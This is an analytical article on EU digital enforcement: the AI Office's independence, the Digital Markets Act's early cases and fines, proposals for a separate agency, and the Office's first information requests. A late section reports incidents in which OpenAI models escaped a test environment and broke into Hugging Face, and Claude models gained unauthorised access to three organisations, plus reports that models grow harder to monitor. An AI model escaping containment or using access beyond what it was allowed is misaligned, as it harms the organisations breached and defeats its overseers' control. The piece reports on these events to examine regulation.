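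Outside experts also need access to the models they are meant to test. The Next Web reported in July that the Office and its evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Since August the Commission has been able to require providers to give access, which should help. But in-house staff still have to decide what to ask for, check the contractors' work and defend the conclusions against a company that knows the model far better than they do.

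### An enforcer with other interests

The EU treaties require the Commission to be "completely independent" in carrying out its duties. Yet it also negotiates trade agreements, proposes laws and tries to attract investment in European AI. Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, lists cases in which the Commission gave way to American pressure, such as suspending work on an EU digital tax in 2021 after the United States threatened tariffs. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) also warns of the opposite bias, in which the Commission could favour European companies by punishing foreign ones too harshly.

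The second bias, in favor of European companies, may matter more for AI. The AI Office is supposed to supervise European developers such as Mistral while also promoting the European AI industry, and the same senior officials sometimes oversee both jobs. An official who finds a serious fault in a European company's model would make trouble for a company the Office is also trying to help.

In December 2025, national governments asked whether the Office would be independent enough for its new work on AI systems. The European Commission replied that the Office had the powers of a market surveillance authority but was not legally one, and was therefore "not subject to the same independence requirements". This may be legally correct, but it does not reassure anyone who thinks a body with those powers should be independent.

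Courts offer only partial protection. Küsters explains in *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* that judges can annul a decision if the Commission took it mainly for a purpose outside the law, though this is hard to prove. They have generally refused to make the Commission open competition cases, and nobody has tested whether the DMA's stricter wording changes that. So a company the Commission treats too harshly can go to court, but the public has little recourse if the Commission quietly drops a case.

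### Did enforcement slow under American pressure?

Küsters tried to measure the effect of Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 by comparing official DMA documents from March 2024 to the inauguration with those from then until mid-May 2026. The documents come from a database compiled by researchers in Düsseldorf and Newcastle. Overall activity rose by 18%, from 3.44 documents a month to 4.05. Formal enforcement decisions fell by 37%, from 1.34 a month to 0.85, while press releases rose by 42%. The database lists twelve public workshops before the inauguration and four after it.

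The fall in decisions is less dramatic than the percentage makes it seem. Multiplying the rates by the length of each period gives about 14 decisions in the first ten and a half months and about 14 in the next sixteen and a half. At the earlier rate, the second period would have had about 22, or eight more. If decisions arrived at random at a constant rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four.

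The figures may also have an innocent explanation. The Commission was still designating gatekeepers in the earlier period, including Booking and Apple's iPad operating system in spring 2024, and this work naturally tailed off. Küsters's own analysis of the documents' vocabulary supports this explanation, since words typical of the earlier period, such as "subsidiaries" and "rebuttal", come from designation cases. A simple count also gives a designation the same weight as a large fine, and the first DMA fines, against Apple and Meta, came after the inauguration. Küsters accepts that the figures are consistent with political interference but do not prove it, and mentions staff shortages as another possible cause.

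Reporting on individual cases is stronger evidence than the count. Zenner and Koomen write that the Commission delayed the Apple and Meta decisions after American tariff threats, and that in early 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally directed the delay of a Google fine that DG COMP had already prepared. The Commission fined Google €890 million in July, two months after Küsters's data end, but adding that decision would barely change the monthly rate. The fine suggests that Washington cannot stop DMA cases altogether, though it may be able to delay them.

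Trump responded to the fine by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Commission officials had said in January that they would step up enforcement in 2026 despite American opposition, according to PYMNTS's *EU Plans to Step Up Enforcement of Digital Rules* (2026). In the autumn Virkkunen repeated that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. But Küsters notes that the Commission has also planned a "dialogue" with the Trump administration about European digital regulation, which suggests that some of it is negotiable.

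### A separate agency

One remedy is to move enforcement from the Commission to an independent agency. Bruegel explains the appeal with a simple game, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose that when the EU enforces a law against an American company, the EU gains 3 points and the United States loses 2, and that a trade war would take 5 points from the EU and another 4 from the United States. If Washington is certain to retaliate, the EU gets −2 if it enforces the law and 0 if it backs down, so the Commission backs down. Now suppose that an independent agency enforces the law whatever the Commission wants. Washington gets −2 if it does nothing and −6 if it retaliates, so the threat no longer makes sense.

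This works only if Washington stops retaliating once it sees that retaliation is useless. If it imposes tariffs anyway, the EU is stuck at −2, and the agency's independence prevents it from backing down. Bruegel expects that the United States could not keep up the tariffs for long. It may be right, but independence doesn't prevent threats. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened Britain over an investigation by Ofcom, a regulator whose investigations the British government does not control.

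Some evidence suggests that independent regulators do better work. Bruegel cites a study of competition authorities in 30 countries that found a link between formal independence and the perceived quality of enforcement, but other research found that the benefit disappears when governments keep control in practice.

Bruegel nevertheless recommends an agency only for the DSA, for now. A separate DMA enforcer would lose its close connection with competition cases, and it and the competition authority might punish a company twice for the same conduct. It would also be the most exposed to the Meroni doctrine, which is named after a 1958 court ruling and prevents the EU from giving agencies wide discretion over policy. The Court of Justice relaxed this limit in 2014, and AMLA will have the power to fine banks, but judging whether a gatekeeper's terms are "fair" could still involve too much discretion.

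Bruegel sees less legal risk for the AI Act, because it regards checking a product against standards as mostly technical work. That seems too optimistic for Article 55, where the enforcer has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Bruegel's main objection to an agency outside the Commission is that the rules are still changing, and the Commission would lose the experts it needs to revise them. The agency might also have little say when lawmakers rewrite the law, and it would take three or four years to set up, which is a very long time given how fast AI changes.

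Zenner and Koomen would go further and convert an existing EU agency that manages health and digital programmes into a Digital Enforcement Agency during the 2028–2034 budget period. It would have 450 to 500 staff covering the DMA, the DSA and GPAI models. The Commission would still decide which companies and models the strictest rules cover, while the agency would investigate and impose fines. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (2024), Novelli, Hacker and colleagues also preferred to divide the work between a Commission department and one or more agencies.

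The AI Act already requires the Commission to review the Office's powers and resources by August 2028 and the case for an agency by August 2029. Even if the Commission favours an agency in the second review, the agency is very unlikely to be running before the early 2030s. A supervisory fee for GPAI providers would also need a change in the law, but the DSA's existing fee could serve as a model, and the money would let the AI Office hire staff without first settling who should control it.

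## What early enforcement has produced

The first gatekeepers have had to comply with the DMA since March 2024. Since then, the Commission has closed one case after the company changed its product, adopted two specification decisions and imposed four fines. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months and has so far only asked questions.

| DMA case | Opened | Decided | Months | Result | Share of yearly turnover |
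|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, browser choice | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 | closed, no fine | – |
| Apple, interoperability (two decisions) | September 2024 | March 2025 | 6 | binding specifications | – |
| Apple, App Store steering | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 | €500 million fine | 0.14% |
| Meta, consent to data use | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 | €200 million fine | 0.13% |
| Google Search | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 | €460 million fine | 0.13% |
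| Google Play | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 | €430 million fine | 0.12% |

### Changes without a fine

On 25 March 2024, 18 days after the duties took effect, the Commission opened five investigations. One concerned Article 6(3), under which Apple must let iPhone users uninstall apps, change default settings and pick a browser from a choice screen. In its annual report, the Commission credits Apple with a "constructive approach". Apple redesigned the choice screen and made it easier to replace its own apps for calls, messages, passwords and translation. The Commission closed the case in April 2025.

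Regulatory dialogue has produced similar changes without any investigation. Microsoft made it easier for users to set a default browser, and Alphabet now lets people schedule daily, weekly or monthly copies of their data instead of filing a new request each time. These changes are useful, but none made a gatekeeper drop a fee or change how it earns money from advertising.

The Commission reached its specification decisions on Apple's interoperability in less than half the time its fastest fine took, partly because it only had to work out what Apple should build and did not have to prove that Apple had broken the law. But Apple still had to build the features, with some deadlines running into 2026, and it has challenged the decisions in court.

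### Four fines

The Commission fined Apple for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store. It fined Meta for making Facebook and Instagram users choose, from late 2023, between letting Meta combine their personal data for advertising and paying a monthly subscription. The DMA requires Meta to offer users who refuse to let it combine their data an equivalent service that uses less of that data.

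The Google Search case is the best documented. In its published decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission found that Alphabet ranked its own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, including services for shopping comparison, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games. The Commission ordered Alphabet to stop, to explain how it would comply, and to make periodic penalty payments if it did not comply.

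The decision also shows how the 28 months were spent. The Commission sent four requests for information between May and August 2024 and had the last reply by 9 September. It sent Alphabet its preliminary findings in March 2025. Alphabet had just reported that it had changed nothing since March 2024 because it believed it already complied. The fine came 16 months after the preliminary findings. Alphabet's right to reply accounts for some of that time, but such a long gap after the Commission had set out its case is consistent with the reports of political delay.

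Even so, this was quick for competition law. The Commission took almost seven years, from 2010 to 2017, to reach its Google Shopping decision, which concerned a single service. But the Google Shopping fine was about five times as large.

All four DMA fines are tiny relative to the companies' turnover, which was about $391 billion for Apple in its 2024 financial year, $165 billion for Meta in 2024 and $403 billion for Alphabet in 2025. At average exchange rates, each fine is between 0.12% and 0.14% of a year's turnover, or roughly half a day's sales, while the maximum is 10%. The similarity between the percentages may be a coincidence, but fines this small will not make a company change a profitable business.

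The daily penalties are a more serious threat than the fines. Alphabet's turnover is close to €1 billion a day, so the maximum penalty of 5% would be about €49 million a day. After 19 days, the total would exceed both Google fines combined. *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission gave Google 60 days to comply, which put the deadline at about 21 September.

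Apple's behaviour suggests that such deadlines matter. In June 2025, as its 60-day deadline approached, it rewrote its European terms to let developers promote outside offers more freely, though it kept charging commission on the resulting sales. Meta took longer, announcing in December 2025 that it would offer a version of Facebook and Instagram with less personalised advertising. Users began to see the new choice in January 2026, nine months after the fine. The Commission plans to gather evidence on how many people use it.

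Some investigations were still under way when the Commission reported in May 2026, including the market investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

### The courts so far

Gatekeepers have lost the main court challenges decided so far. The General Court, using a fast-track procedure, upheld ByteDance's designation in July 2024, ten months after the Commission made it. Apple's challenge, filed in November 2023, took far longer. Apple argued, among other things, that its app stores were not a single service and that the DMA's interoperability duty was unlawful. It lost on 8 July 2026 (Digital Journal, *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules*, 2026).

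These rulings make it harder for a large platform to escape the law, but the courts have not yet ruled on whether the Commission correctly found a breach or set a reasonable fine. Apple and Meta have appealed against their fines, and those cases will be the first to test these questions. If the judges annul the Meta decision, the Commission will have to reconsider what counts as a free choice about personal data, and other gatekeepers may change their consent screens too.

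### Has the DMA changed markets?

The Commission concluded in April 2026 that the Digital Markets Act was fit for purpose. In its staff working document, it reported that when given the choice, more than 45% of users refuse to let some gatekeepers combine their data, and up to 90% refuse in certain cases. These refusals reduce the amount of data gatekeepers combine, which is one of the law's aims.

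Refusal rates are a poor measure of competition. A user who refuses to let Google combine data across its services is still using Google. The rates also depend on how a company designs the screen, as the Commission points out, so a rate of 90% may partly reflect the wording and the position of the buttons. The Commission's staff reported that respondents saw greater uptake of some rival services, but cautioned that some effects were not yet fully observable. The next review is due in 2029.

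BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, is much less satisfied. Its November 2026 report, *Cosmetic compliance*, summarises evidence it sent the Commission between June 2025 and June 2026 on every gatekeeper except Booking. BEUC alleges that most of them use biased screen designs and psychological nudges to keep people from choosing alternatives, and that several are delaying compliance with the duties that matter most to their business models. These include steering, interoperability and rival app distribution for Apple, and price controls for Amazon.

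BEUC campaigns for stronger enforcement, and the breaches it lists are likely rather than proven. Its evidence predates the Google fines, so it cannot show whether they worked. Still, its second allegation fits the Commission's own record well. Apple cooperated over a browser choice screen but fought over App Store commissions. Alphabet improved its data transfer tools but did not change its search rankings. Dialogue seems to work when compliance costs a company little, but the Commission has needed a formal decision, and sometimes more, when compliance is expensive.

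Apple complains that the DMA makes its European products worse. Since 2024 it has kept the EU from getting iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control their phone from a Mac, and it blames the interoperability rules. A delay to its new AI version of Siri then drew wider public attention to the argument, according to Euronews' *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (2026).

Users lose out when Apple delays features in the EU, but it is difficult to say how much of that loss the law causes. Apple could launch a feature and open it to other companies' devices at the same time. Sometimes this may be hard to do safely, and sometimes Apple may prefer to withhold the feature and let the EU take the blame. Outsiders can't easily tell which. A fair assessment of the DMA has to count these delays as a harm to users, and the Commission's figures on consent don't cover them.

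### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office almost certainly sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its new powers took effect. Mätzler gives that date. Other reports give 29 August or 1 September, but two news outlets had already reported the requests on 26 August.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests. Copyright was the broader subject of the requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Office wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions about copyright.

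The AI Office also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office wanted to know how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It did not question every developer of these models, because it had already been in close talks with some of them. In October, Virkkunen added that the questions covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

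A company that ignores a request receives a second one before it risks a fine for not answering. The public has learned little about safety from these requests so far. The Commission has published neither the replies nor a full list of recipients, but Virkkunen confirmed in October that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

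### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Days later, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, officials said in a wire report carried by Euronext.

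The AI Office began informally with two companies, which handed over documents voluntarily, but it judged the documents insufficient and made formal requests. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's page about the panel. By November, the Commission had also asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

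In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a Commission spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, model evaluations or fines under the GPAI chapter.

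### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

If the Commission opens these cases, it will first have to show that the AI Act applies. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether this exemption protects the two companies.

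Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to call an escaped agent a product that someone has put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Office would not police testing as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU.

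The virus comparison explains why someone should be responsible, but not why this law makes the AI Office responsible. The exemption depends on whether a company has placed the model on the market, not on whether the model has caused harm there. Under the Act, testing in real-world conditions falls outside the exemption, but legislators wrote that phrase for planned trials, and applying it to an accident is awkward.

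Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which suggests that the law covers at least some of what happens inside the laboratory. A company that already sells an advanced model in the EU could therefore have to account for how it developed and tested that model. It is less clear that the duty extends to a different model that the company has never released, so the outcome of the cases may depend on which models escaped and when each went on sale.

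The dates also complicate any fine. Both companies disclosed their incidents before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The duties already applied, but EU law generally bars penalties that were not in force at the time of the conduct. The Commission would probably be safer alleging that poor risk assessments or weak security continued after 2 August than trying to punish the break-ins themselves. This may be why it keeps asking what the companies have changed.

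If Scannell is right, the AI Office could ask a company to recall a dangerous model but could do little about one that caused damage before its release. Companies might still be liable under other laws that cover computer intrusions. But the EU's main law on advanced AI would have a large gap just as models were becoming capable of causing harm during tests.

### The two enforcers after four months

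The DMA teams had done much more by the same stage than the AI Office has. The table counts time from the date when both the duties and the Commission's powers were in force.

| First four months | DMA, from 7 March 2024 | AI Office, from 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First formal step | proceedings, after 18 days | requests for information, after 22 days |
| Formal proceedings | 6 | 0 |
| Preliminary findings of a breach | 2 | 0 |
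| Fines | 0 | 0 |

The lack of fines from the AI Office means very little, because the first DMA fines came more than 13 months after the DMA's duties took effect. The Office had already spent a year in talks with providers, however, so the lack of proceedings means somewhat more.

But the DMA teams had an easier start because they were investigating familiar practices and rivals were eager to complain. Under the DSA, where the Commission has to judge risk assessments as the AI Office does, it opened its first proceedings, against X, just under four months after the strictest duties took effect. If the AI Office opens the OpenAI and Anthropic cases in December or January, it will be only slightly slower.

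Four months of enforcement are enough to show that the Office is willing to use its powers, but not whether it will impose an unwelcome decision on a company that refuses to cooperate. The DMA's record on this is mixed. The Commission took over two years to reach such a decision against Google, even though the evidence was visible on screen.

The AI Office's choice of first case will therefore matter. It would quickly win a case over a missing training summary, but in a case over the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents it would have to defend its reading of the law, its technical judgement and its timing all at once.
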